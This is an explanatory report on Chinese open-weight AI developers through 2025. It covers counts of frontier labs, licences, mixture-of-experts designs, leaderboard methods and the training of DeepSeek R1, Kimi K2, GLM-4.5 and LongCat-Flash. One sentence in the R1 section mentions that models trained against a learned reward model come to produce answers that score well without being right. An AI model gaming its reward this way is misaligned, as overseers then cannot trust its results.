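# China's Open-Weight AI Developers: How Many Compete at the Frontier, and How the American Field Compares

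## What Stanford reported and the terms needed to read it

Open-weight AI models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. By late 2025 Chinese developers were publishing most of the strongest ones, but public attention outside China had settled on one firm, the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers. A week later the chip-maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. A year on, people were citing a dozen Chinese developers, by some accounts all level with the best in the world. Whether that figure is right depends on what is being counted, and so does any comparison with the American field.

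### The brief and its "dozen"

The figure comes from *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), a policy brief that aimed to cover the whole Chinese field rather than one company. Five Stanford policy researchers and computer scientists wrote it: Caroline Meinhardt, Sabina Nong, Graham Webster, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Christopher Manning. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published it on 16 December 2025 with DigiChina, a Stanford project that studies Chinese technology policy. The data stop at 4 December. Arena, the public leaderboard behind much of the brief's evidence, added DeepSeek's V3.2 that same day, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. That was too late for the brief's table, which includes only an experimental predecessor of the model.

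Much of the brief concerns business models, the role of the Chinese state and policy abroad. The count appears in one sentence in the part on technology, which says that more than a dozen Chinese organisations "continue to develop and release powerful AI models openly".

The technology news site The Decoder covered the brief in January 2026 in *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. According to the article's summary box, at least a dozen Chinese developers are "building AI models that match global competition". The first sentence calls the models state-of-the-art. Later, the article describes more than a dozen organisations "openly publishing high-performance models", which is much closer to Stanford's wording.

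Stanford's sentence and The Decoder's summary make different claims. By Stanford's description, an organisation qualifies if it keeps releasing powerful models openly. Stanford sets no threshold for "powerful", so an institute with one good small model might qualify. The Decoder's summary is true only if each of the dozen can compete with the best models from anywhere. The summary also omits the word "openly", so a developer could qualify with a model it never released.

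Meinhardt and colleagues wrote that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead" of their global counterparts. This claim describes Chinese models as a group, and it could be true even if only the best three or four laboratories had caught up. The Decoder's summary combines the number of developers from one passage with the performance claim from another. The same article also reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months since 2023. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a dozen Chinese developers matching the competition.

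The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already made a more cautious claim. Its *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* (2025) put four American companies at the top of the firm's index, with "over a dozen others (mostly from China)" some months behind.

Meinhardt and colleagues named 13 Chinese organisations in their text:

- **Singled out as the best known:** DeepSeek, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group whose models carry the name Qwen.
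- **The "AI tigers", six start-ups that investors and media group together:** Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI.
- **A non-profit research institute:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.
- **Established technology companies:** Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance.

A fourteenth, the delivery company Meituan, appears only in the brief's leaderboard table, where nine of the 13 have no entry at all.

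Stanford's list was not meant to be complete, since the brief places "a comprehensive mapping" of the Chinese field outside its scope. The brief describes the four model families it profiles (Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5) as handpicked. For the "dozen", it links to Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*, in which Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand ranked 19 laboratories in the summer of 2025. Their ranking is "not a list of raw ability, but outputs". It includes 11 of Stanford's 13 names and leaves out Baichuan and 01.AI.

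Their 19 entries represent fewer than 19 Chinese developers, if a developer is an organisation that trains and releases models under its own name. Two entries are separate arms of Alibaba, and Lambert and Brand call another, Skywork, Singaporean. "More than a dozen" still easily holds as a count of Chinese developers that release models. Its source's authors did not rank ability, so it cannot be used to count how many match the frontier.

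### Open weights, licences and model size

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps those numbers on its own servers and offers access through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, keep their data in-house, and train the model further for a particular job.

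Full open source also requires releasing the training data and training code, so that outsiders could in principle rebuild the model. Meinhardt and colleagues called this uncommon. For the four families they profiled, they listed weights, architecture and code as open, but did not list training data. In *Latest open artifacts (#16)*, Lambert and Brand (2025) described some exceptions as truly open, including two American models, Olmo 3 and Stanford's Marin. Counting only fully open-source models would therefore give quite a different result from counting by open weights, and would probably favor the United States more.

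A company can have both open and closed models, so its best leaderboard score may belong to a model that the public can't download. In autumn 2026, Arena still labelled some of Alibaba's entries proprietary. Baidu's chief executive had long argued for closed models, but the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025. Lambert and Brand wondered that summer whether it would do the same for later models.

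A model's licence determines what people who download it may legally do with it. MIT and Apache 2.0, both standard in ordinary software, are permissive licences that allow almost any use, modification and redistribution. Apache 2.0 also grants users rights to any patents the developer holds on the model's contents, which protects them from being sued over those patents. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, while DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 came under MIT. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that requires attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Few users will reach those limits, though some critics think the clause goes against the spirit of open source. Lambert and Brand found the licences on Tencent's language models unusually strict for a Chinese company, and thought they dampened interest in the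 models. Because licences differ, a business may reasonably treat two downloadable models with similar scores very differently.

Model sizes also need careful reading, because many of these models use a design called mixture of experts. In a conventional, or dense, model, every parameter helps process every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count, the number of parameters each token passes through, determines most of the computation.

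As a rule of thumb, processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, so each token takes roughly 2 × 32 billion = 64 billion operations. A dense model of 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, takes 810 billion. Although the dense model is less than half as large, it needs nearly 13 times the computation. The rule omits some computation, notably the part that grows with the length of the text, but the order of magnitude holds. The table applies the rule to the largest models of the four families and to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The sizes for gpt-oss-120b come from OpenLM's *Chatbot Arena +*.

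| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Operations per token (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | about 1,000 | 32 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 37 | 74 |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 | 32 | 64 |
| Qwen3 | 235 | 22 | 44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 5.1 | about 10 |
| Dense model | 405 | 405 | 810 |

The design reduces computation but not memory use. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2's weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which would fill 13 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people can therefore run such a model at home, although anyone may download it. Meinhardt and colleagues linked the design's popularity in China to American export controls, which limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, making models that need less computation more attractive. The design originated outside China, and the French company Mistral had used it earlier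 in its Mixtral models.

### How the scores are made

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, scores models by people's preferences. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena's *FAQ* compares to the Elo ratings of chess players, finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Arena's creators stopped using Elo itself in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), but the note to the brief's table still uses the name. Model A beats model B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), where A and B are their scores. A lead of 20 points means winning about 53 per cent of votes, and a lead of 70 points about 60 per cent. Voters can be swayed by presentation, so LMSYS (2024) added answer length, headings, bold text and lists to the calculation to separate style from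 substance. Every score has a margin of error, and under Arena's rules a model can share first place if no other model's margin lies wholly above its own. When Arena changed its weighting of votes in July 2025, the margins widened and ties became more common. Meinhardt and colleagues reported that the best models from four Chinese developers were tied for first with the leading American ones. This means the votes were not enough to rank them, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. Developers also have some room to game the scores, because the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* lets them test several unreleased versions of a model anonymously and then release whichever one voters liked.

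A composite index combines results from several fixed tests, or benchmarks, into one number. For its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under common settings, so it doesn't rely on developers' own reports, and takes a weighted average. Version 3.0, which was current when Stanford collected its data, had ten tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the version current in November 2026, which has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. By then the firm had removed or replaced all ten of the earlier tests, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Mistral Large 3 has a score of 40 in the brief's table. Raschka (2026) recorded 26 for its successor, Mistral Large 4, under version 5.0, and the drop almost certainly reflects harder tests rather than a worse model. Epoch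 AI's Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks in the version Stanford used, instead uses item response theory. This technique estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that models that took different tests can share a scale. A benchmark guide by aidanvyas gives two fixed points on the scale, 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The seven-month lag that The Decoder reported comes from this scale. The lag compares the two countries' leading models and doesn't measure how far behind a twelfth Chinese developer might be.

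## 2023 to June 2025: Chinese labs move from Llama copies and closed models to their own open releases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training such models. Chinese companies rushed to respond, and many initially built on Meta's Llama or its architecture, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. A lab could continue training Meta's weights on Chinese text, or it could copy only the layout of the network and train its own parameters from scratch. 01.AI did the latter with its first Yi models, and critics complained in late 2023 that it had not clearly acknowledged using Llama's architecture.

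Other developers had their own model families early. Alibaba introduced Qwen in April 2023 and soon published weights for models of many sizes. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging DeepSeek's models, V2 was the strongest open mixture-of-experts model of its time. Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun began as closed providers, according to Interconnects' ranking. Baidu did too; its chief executive, Robin Li, favored closed models.

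At first, few people built on Chinese models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted new derivatives, which are models made by adapting another developer's released weights, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Chinese models were the base for 10 per cent of new derivatives in November 2023, and Qwen alone for 1 per cent in January 2024. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024. Lambert and Brand treat the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024 as the turning point. They also report that Qwen became the most common base in June 2024, but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam, so September is the safer date.

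### Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3

Alibaba released more than 100 open models in the Qwen2.5 family during 2024, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). The largest was a dense model with 72 billion parameters. DeepSeek later ran the same in-house tests on this model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and its own V3, and published the scores in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The table gives some of these scores. All three are base models, meaning they have not yet been trained for conversation.

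| Test | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions) | 58.3 | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.4 | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 53.0 | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 79.8 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 71.9 | 82.7 | 82.9 |

Qwen2.5 had less than a fifth of Llama's parameters, yet it scored higher on mathematics and on the multiple-choice questions. It scored much lower on factual recall. The American lead in open models was therefore thin before DeepSeek V3 came out on 26 December 2024.

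V3 ended that lead on Arena. Lambert and Brand plotted the score of the best open model from each region over time, and China's best passed America's that December. They found much the same result on Artificial Analysis's index. Since the plot tracks only the top model from each region, and V3 was the Chinese model that moved ahead, this shows only that one Chinese developer had overtaken Meta.

The training cost attracted nearly as much attention as the scores. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with earlier export rules. Training took 2.788 million GPU hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That sum excludes salaries, earlier research and trial runs, so it is a poor estimate of what a competitor would have to spend to build V3 from scratch.

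Part of the saving came from an unusual version of the mixture-of-experts design. Most layers of V3 contain 256 small "routed" experts and one "shared" expert. The shared expert processes every token, so it can learn patterns common to all text and the routed experts don't each have to. To choose among the routed experts, the network compares the token's internal representation with each expert's learned vector and computes a score between 0 and 1. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the network rescales their scores to sum to 1. The layer then weights the eight routed results by those scores and adds them to the shared expert's result.

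Using small ("fine-grained") experts allows many more combinations. A layer in MiniMax's January 2025 model selects two of 32 larger experts, which gives 496 possible pairs. A layer in DeepSeek's model selects eight of 256, which gives about 400 trillion possible sets, although DeepSeek's limit on how many machines a token can be sent to rules out many of them. Each token uses nine of the 257 experts in a DeepSeek layer, or 3.5 per cent. The active share of the whole model is higher, at 37 of 671 billion parameters or 5.5 per cent, because the attention layers and some other parts run for every token.

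Such a model can fail in training if a few experts receive most tokens, improve fastest and then receive even more. The usual remedy is a penalty for uneven loads, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which eight experts the network picks. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. In a trial on a 229-billion-parameter model, replacing the penalty with the bonus raised the HumanEval score from 40.2 to 46.3 and improved most other results, though the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

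### How DeepSeek made R1

R1 has the same network as V3, so the difference lies entirely in training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with V3's base model and an experiment that they named R1-Zero. They gave it no worked solutions to imitate. They used only reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, came from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics. It repeats four steps:

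1. The model writes 16 answers to a question whose answer software can check.
2. The software scores each answer by fixed rules. A correct result, or code that passes its tests, earns a reward, and so does placing the reasoning between the required markers.
3. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group. The advantage of answer *i* is A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, where r_i is its reward and the other two terms describe all 16 rewards.
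4. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those in answers with a negative one less likely. Clipping limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

If four of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of only 0.58, so a correct answer changes the model more when correct answers are rare. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

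The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, normally needs a second network, about the same size as the model being trained, to predict the expected reward. Using the group's average reward as the baseline removes the need for that network and saves much of the memory and computation. DeepSeek also avoided using another neural network to score the reasoning, because in long training runs models tend to learn to produce answers that score well without being right.

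R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers grew longer, and it used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often. Some of this gain may have come from the plentiful reasoning in V3's original training data, including text from OpenAI's models on ordinary web pages. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model. That small model reached 22.3 per cent, against 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own conversational version. The method therefore seems to help, although the much larger gain on V3 suggests that the quality of the starting model matters a great deal.

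R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make R1, the team first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. They collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the resulting model, added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks, and trained on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. These later stages barely changed the AIME score, which finished at 79.8, but R1 scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, compared with 24.7 for R1-Zero.

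DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January as performing "on par with OpenAI-o1". The two models scored about the same on mathematics and programming contests. R1 scored 79.8 on AIME and o1 scored 79.2, while on the contest site Codeforces R1 reached the 96.3rd percentile and o1 the 96.6th. OpenAI's model was clearly ahead on graduate-level science questions (75.7 to 71.5) and short factual ones (47.0 to 30.1). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because access to the model from mainland China was difficult. Arena, an outside evaluator, ranked R1 joint first with o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January, with its correction for style switched on.

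Guo and colleagues put the cost of the additional training at $294,000, again at $2 an hour. This is on top of V3's $5.576 million and excludes the same costs.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It trained four Qwen and two Llama models on the 800,000 samples prepared for R1, without reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 72.6 per cent on AIME. When the team ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model, it scored 47.0 per cent. A lab with limited computing power could therefore get better results with less computation by training on R1's outputs than by trying to reproduce R1's training.

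V3's terms had restricted some uses, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, but DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and told users that they could distil it freely, sell what they made and train on outputs from its API. The six small models instead follow the licences of their base models, which are Apache 2.0 for Qwen and Meta's own licence for Llama, as the software company Modular noted.

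### The field widens, January to June 2025

By June 2025 at least seven other Chinese companies had released their own open-weight language models. The table lists the main ones, showing the largest text model where a release included several.

| Model | Developer | Date in 2025 | Total / active parameters (billions) | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | MiniMax | 15 January | 456 / 45.9 | MiniMax's own |
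| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 29 April | 235 / 22 | Apache 2.0 |
| MiMo-7B | Xiaomi | 30 April | 7 / 7 | MIT |
| dots.llm1 | Xiaohongshu | 6 June | 142 / 14 | MIT |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | 16 June | 456 / 45.9 | Apache 2.0 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | Tencent | 27 June | 80 / 13 | Tencent's own |
| ERNIE 4.5 | Baidu | 30 June | 300 / 47 | Apache 2.0 |
| Pangu Pro MoE | Huawei | 30 June | 72 / 16 | Huawei's own |

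MiniMax concentrated on long texts. Language models use attention to relate tokens to one another. Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the work. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes a model that uses a fast version of linear attention in seven of every eight layers and standard attention in the eighth. MiniMax trained it on texts of up to a million tokens and found that it could handle four million in use. In the company's own tests, the model matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then among the best American models that didn't reason at length before answering.

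In June 2025, MiniMax released M1, which added reasoning to the same network (Chen et al., 2025, *MiniMax-M1*). Reasoning models write very long answers, so attention that needs little computation is especially useful to them. According to MiniMax, M1's context, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is eight times that of R1.

Alibaba released Qwen3 in the same month as Meta's Llama 4. Qwen3 has six dense models and two mixture-of-experts models, starting at 0.6 billion parameters, and supports 119 languages. Users can choose between step-by-step reasoning and a direct answer within one model. The largest version has about a third of R1's parameters, but Alibaba reported that it scored 85.7 per cent on AIME 2024, above R1's 79.8. Arena's voters rated the two almost equally, with 1373 points for R1 and 1369 for the first Qwen3 flagship in the table that Meinhardt and colleagues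 published in December.

Two newcomers were better known for other products. The phone maker Xiaomi started with a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, and reported that it beat OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and code. Interconnects was unsure that summer whether Xiaomi meant to compete at the frontier or was mainly publishing research. Xiaohongshu, the social network known abroad as RedNote, described its first language model as comparable to Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-72B was almost nine months old by then, so Xiaohongshu was not claiming to match the best models.

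Tencent reported 87.3 per cent on AIME for Hunyuan-A13B, higher than Alibaba's figure for a model three times as large. But its licence doesn't apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, so people there can download the files but don't have Tencent's permission to use them. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 release contained ten models, and the company reported that its large base model beat DeepSeek V3's on 22 of 28 benchmarks. Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE with a smaller dense model and reported that Pangu Pro MoE outperformed the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Critics soon accused Huawei of reusing Qwen weights in Pangu. In the view of Interconnects, Huawei releases models mostly to show what its own AI chips can do.

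The developers reported nearly all these results themselves, and their reliance on AIME 2024 is a weakness. The competition has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, more than the gap between Alibaba's and Tencent's scores. Its questions had also been public for over a year. Guo and colleagues filtered copies of test questions out of their training data but acknowledged that their filter could miss paraphrases.

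The Stanford brief's table lists the 25 highest-scoring open models on Arena in December 2025. Only four of them had been available by the end of June: three from DeepSeek (R1, its May update and the March update of V3) and one from Alibaba (the first Qwen3 flagship). Newer models held most of the places by December, which puts all the spring releases at a disadvantage. Even so, none of the early models from MiniMax, Xiaomi, Xiaohongshu, Tencent, Baidu or Huawei was on the list. By mid-2025 many Chinese companies were releasing models, but the evidence that more than two of them were leading the open field is weak.

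### Did R1 cause the switch?

Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents R1 as the catalyst for the Chinese turn to open models. Baidu is the clearest supporting example. In mid-February 2025, less than four weeks after R1's release, it announced that it would open ERNIE 4.5 at the end of June. On a February earnings call, Li said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much opening its best models could help adoption. Moonshot AI's timing also fits, since it published Moonlight, a small experimental language model, on 22 February. Interconnects reported that StepFun also turned to open releases after R1.

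MiniMax (2025) announced the open release of MiniMax-01 on 15 January, five days before R1 came out, and KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* confirms the date. This contradicts Interconnects' description of MiniMax as another company that changed its strategy after R1. V3 may have influenced the decision to release openly, since it had been public for almost three weeks when MiniMax made the announcement.

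Tencent published the weights of a large language model, Hunyuan-Large, in November 2024, earlier than Hugging Face's account suggests. According to Hugging Face, Tencent first built DeepSeek's models into its consumer products and only later began releasing its own, with the pace picking up from May 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek had been releasing open models for longer than Tencent.

R1 may also have helped more practically, by giving other companies a method and a source of training data. Hugging Face argues that cheap, open reasoning made it practical for companies such as Xiaomi and Xiaohongshu to build models around their own businesses. Xiaomi's MiMo appeared 100 days after R1, which is enough time to apply DeepSeek's approach to reasoning. But Xiaomi had probably begun training the underlying model before R1 came out. If so, R1 affected how Xiaomi finished the project more than its decision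 to start it.

Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) records that Apache 2.0 became close to the default licence for Chinese open models after R1. Alibaba had already used it for every size of Qwen2.5 except the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions, which had more restrictive licences. It extended Apache 2.0 to its flagship with Qwen3. Tencent and Huawei, however, kept their own licences.

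Jin and colleagues attribute the shift to American export controls, which made models that Chinese firms could run and adapt themselves more valuable, and to the state's encouragement of open source. That encouragement long predates R1, as the government's 2017 AI plan and its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 both promoted open source. The researchers also measured how often developers copied, or "forked", software projects related to language models around the time of major American policy announcements. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference is consistent with their explanation, but forks reflect what programmers were using, and companies may have had other reasons for releasing their models openly.

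R1 convincingly explains the timing of the switch to open releases at Baidu, and probably at Moonshot AI and StepFun, all of which had kept their main models closed. It can't explain why Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and MiniMax published large models before R1 came out. Export controls and state policy may help explain that earlier openness, but they applied to every Chinese lab, so they don't explain why some stayed closed until 2025.

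## July to December 2025: more Chinese labs reach the top of the open leaderboards

At the end of June 2025, only DeepSeek and Alibaba had a strong claim to lead in open models. By December, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax had also released models at or near the top of the field, and several companies with little record in open language models had released large ones. In the spring, most developers advertised scores in competition mathematics, but from July they mostly advertised agents. Agents are models that work through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a command line, reading the results and choosing the next step.

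The benchmark they quoted most often for this was SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model 500 real bug reports from open-source software projects. A bug counts as solved if the model's changes make the project's tests pass.

### July: Kimi K2, new Qwen3 models, GLM-4.5 and Step3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 on 11 July under its modified MIT licence. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 50% more than DeepSeek V3, and 32 billion of them are active. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Kimi K2* that they trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens without a "loss spike", a sudden jump in the model's error that can force a costly return to an earlier copy.

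They credited a change to the optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately. Moonshot used a newer one, Muon, which treats a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate. In the company's earlier experiments with Moonlight, Muon clearly beat AdamW with the same amount of computation and text. Good text is scarce, so an optimiser that gets more from each token is valuable.

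But Muon caused problems in larger models. In attention, each token has a "query" vector and each earlier token a "key" vector. The product of the two, called a logit, determines how much the token draws on the earlier one. In Bai and colleagues' trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest logits quickly passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. Capping the logits would not have stopped the queries and keys themselves from growing. Another common remedy, normalising the queries and keys, doesn't work with the compressed form of attention that K2 shares with DeepSeek's models.

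Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys:

1. Training makes an ordinary Muon update.
2. For each attention head (one of 64 attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer), the software looks up S, the largest logit in the current batch.
3. If S is above a threshold τ, which Moonshot set at 100, the software computes γ = τ / S.
4. It multiplies the head's query weights and its key weights by √γ. Since a logit is the product of a query and a key, it shrinks by the factor γ.

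If a head's largest logit reaches 400, for example, γ is 0.25 and the method halves both sets of weights, so the same text would produce a logit of 100. All the heads share the part of the key that encodes a token's position, so the method leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ.

Only a few heads had logits that grew out of control, so clipping each head separately left the rest of the network unchanged. In the full run, the largest logits rose to 100, stayed there for about the first 30 per cent of training and then fell without further adjustment. The evidence that K2 needed the clipping comes from the smaller trial, because a second full-size run without it would have been very expensive.

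The rest of the network resembles DeepSeek V3, but with 384 routed experts per layer instead of 256 and half as many attention heads. In small experiments with eight active experts, a model with 384 experts needed about 41 per cent less computation to reach a given error than one with 64. Keeping V3's 128 heads would have reduced the error by only about 1 per cent, while adding 83 per cent to the computation for a text of 128,000 tokens. That small gain would not justify the extra computation for agents, which accumulate long records of their own work. To teach tool use, Moonshot simulated thousands of tools and the users who might need them, and trained on the attempts that another model judged successful.

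In Moonshot's own tests, K2 scored 65.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified without reasoning at length before answering. The independent evidence came from Arena, where K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on 17 July, after just over 3,000 votes.

Alibaba updated Qwen3 later that month. It dropped the switch between reasoning and direct answers that it had introduced in April and instead released a separate version of its 235-billion-parameter model for each. The reasoning version scored 94.1 per cent on AIME 2024 in tests that Z.ai published, compared with the 85.7 per cent Alibaba had reported for the April model. Alibaba then released Qwen3-Coder, a programming model with 480 billion parameters, 35 billion of them active. It released all of these models under the Apache 2.0 licence. In September it added Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters but only 3 billion active,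 and uses linear attention in most layers. Alibaba kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed.

Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University, released GLM-4.5 on 28 July under the MIT licence, with 355 billion parameters and 32 billion active. A smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion. Z.ai's main idea concerned training. A model that practises mathematics, web searches and ordinary conversation all at once has to learn from very different kinds of feedback. Z.ai and Tsinghua researchers explained in *GLM-4.5* (2025) how they separated the work and then put it back together:

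1. They trained three specialist models from the same base, for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general conversation. Each began with a small set of worked examples and then learned by reinforcement.
2. They collected millions of answers from the specialists. They discarded repetitive or truncated text, wrong answers to questions with a checkable result, and attempts at agent tasks that did not reach the intended end.
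3. They trained the base model on what remained. Some examples included long reasoning and others had none, so the combined model learned both to reason and to reply directly.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning on the combined model.

The specialists are complete models, unlike the "experts" inside a mixture-of-experts network. Z.ai calls the third step self-distillation because the teachers and the student come from the same base model. For agent tasks, the team repeated the cycle when a specialist stopped improving, using its best answers as the starting examples for a new round with harder tasks.

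As with R1, the model learned nothing from problems it always solved or always failed, so the team adjusted the difficulty as training went on. In an experiment on a smaller model, progress on AIME levelled off with moderately hard problems, then resumed when the researchers switched to problems the model had failed eight times out of eight but could solve at least once in 512 attempts.

Z.ai reported that GLM-4.5 scored 64.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and ranked third overall among open and closed models on 12 benchmarks. It also wrote that the model beat existing open models "across the board". That claim was too strong, since K2 had a slightly higher SWE-bench score and Alibaba's new model had a higher AIME score.

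StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, released Step3 at the end of the month. The model accepts images as well as text and has 321 billion parameters, 38 billion of them active, and an Apache 2.0 licence. StepFun designed it to be cheap to run, with the attention and expert layers on separate groups of processors. The company reported up to 4,039 tokens per second per processor, compared with 2,324 for DeepSeek V3 in the same set-up.

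### August and September: DeepSeek V3.1, Seed-OSS, LongCat-Flash and GLM-4.6

DeepSeek released V3.1 on 21 August under the MIT licence. It kept V3's size and combined direct answers and R1-style reasoning in one model, just as Alibaba was separating them. DeepSeek reported 66.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.6 for its May update of R1. Three developers had now published scores between 64.2 and 66.0 within six weeks. With 500 problems and a success rate of about 65 per cent, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the results are too close to rank the three.

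The day before, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had released Seed-OSS-36B under Apache 2.0. It is a dense model with 36 billion parameters, and users can set how many tokens it may use for reasoning. ByteDance reported a score of 91.7 per cent on AIME 2024. Brand and Lambert's *2025 Open Models Year in Review* describes the model as ByteDance's first capable open language model and says the group's papers suggest stronger research than its open releases do.

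Meituan, the delivery company, was a more surprising entrant. It released LongCat-Flash under the MIT licence at the start of September. The model has 560 billion parameters and activates between 18.6 and 31.3 billion of them depending on the token, averaging about 27 billion.

The amount of computation varies because some tokens are much easier to predict than others. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes adding "zero-computation" experts to each layer, which return their input unchanged. The router picks the same number of experts for every token, so a token gets less processing when more of its experts are zero-computation ones. The team tested this on two small models with the same average computation. One always used eight ordinary experts. The other picked 12 experts per token, of which eight were ordinary on average, and it had a lower error throughout the comparison.

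Without correction, the network selects the empty experts too rarely. Meituan therefore adopted the adjustable bonus that DeepSeek used to balance its experts and added a target for how often each ordinary expert should be selected. The remaining selections go to the empty experts. In the full training run, the average number of ordinary experts used per token settled within 1 per cent of eight. The standard deviation grew to about three, so the amount of computation varied widely between tokens.

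All the benchmark results in the report are Meituan's own. LongCat-Flash scored 67.7 on τ²-bench, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent, while Moonshot had reported 66.1 for K2. Meituan claimed a clear lead only on VitaBench, a test it built from tasks resembling its own business. It put more emphasis on the model's speed and price, reporting over 100 tokens per second at a cost of $0.70 per million output tokens.

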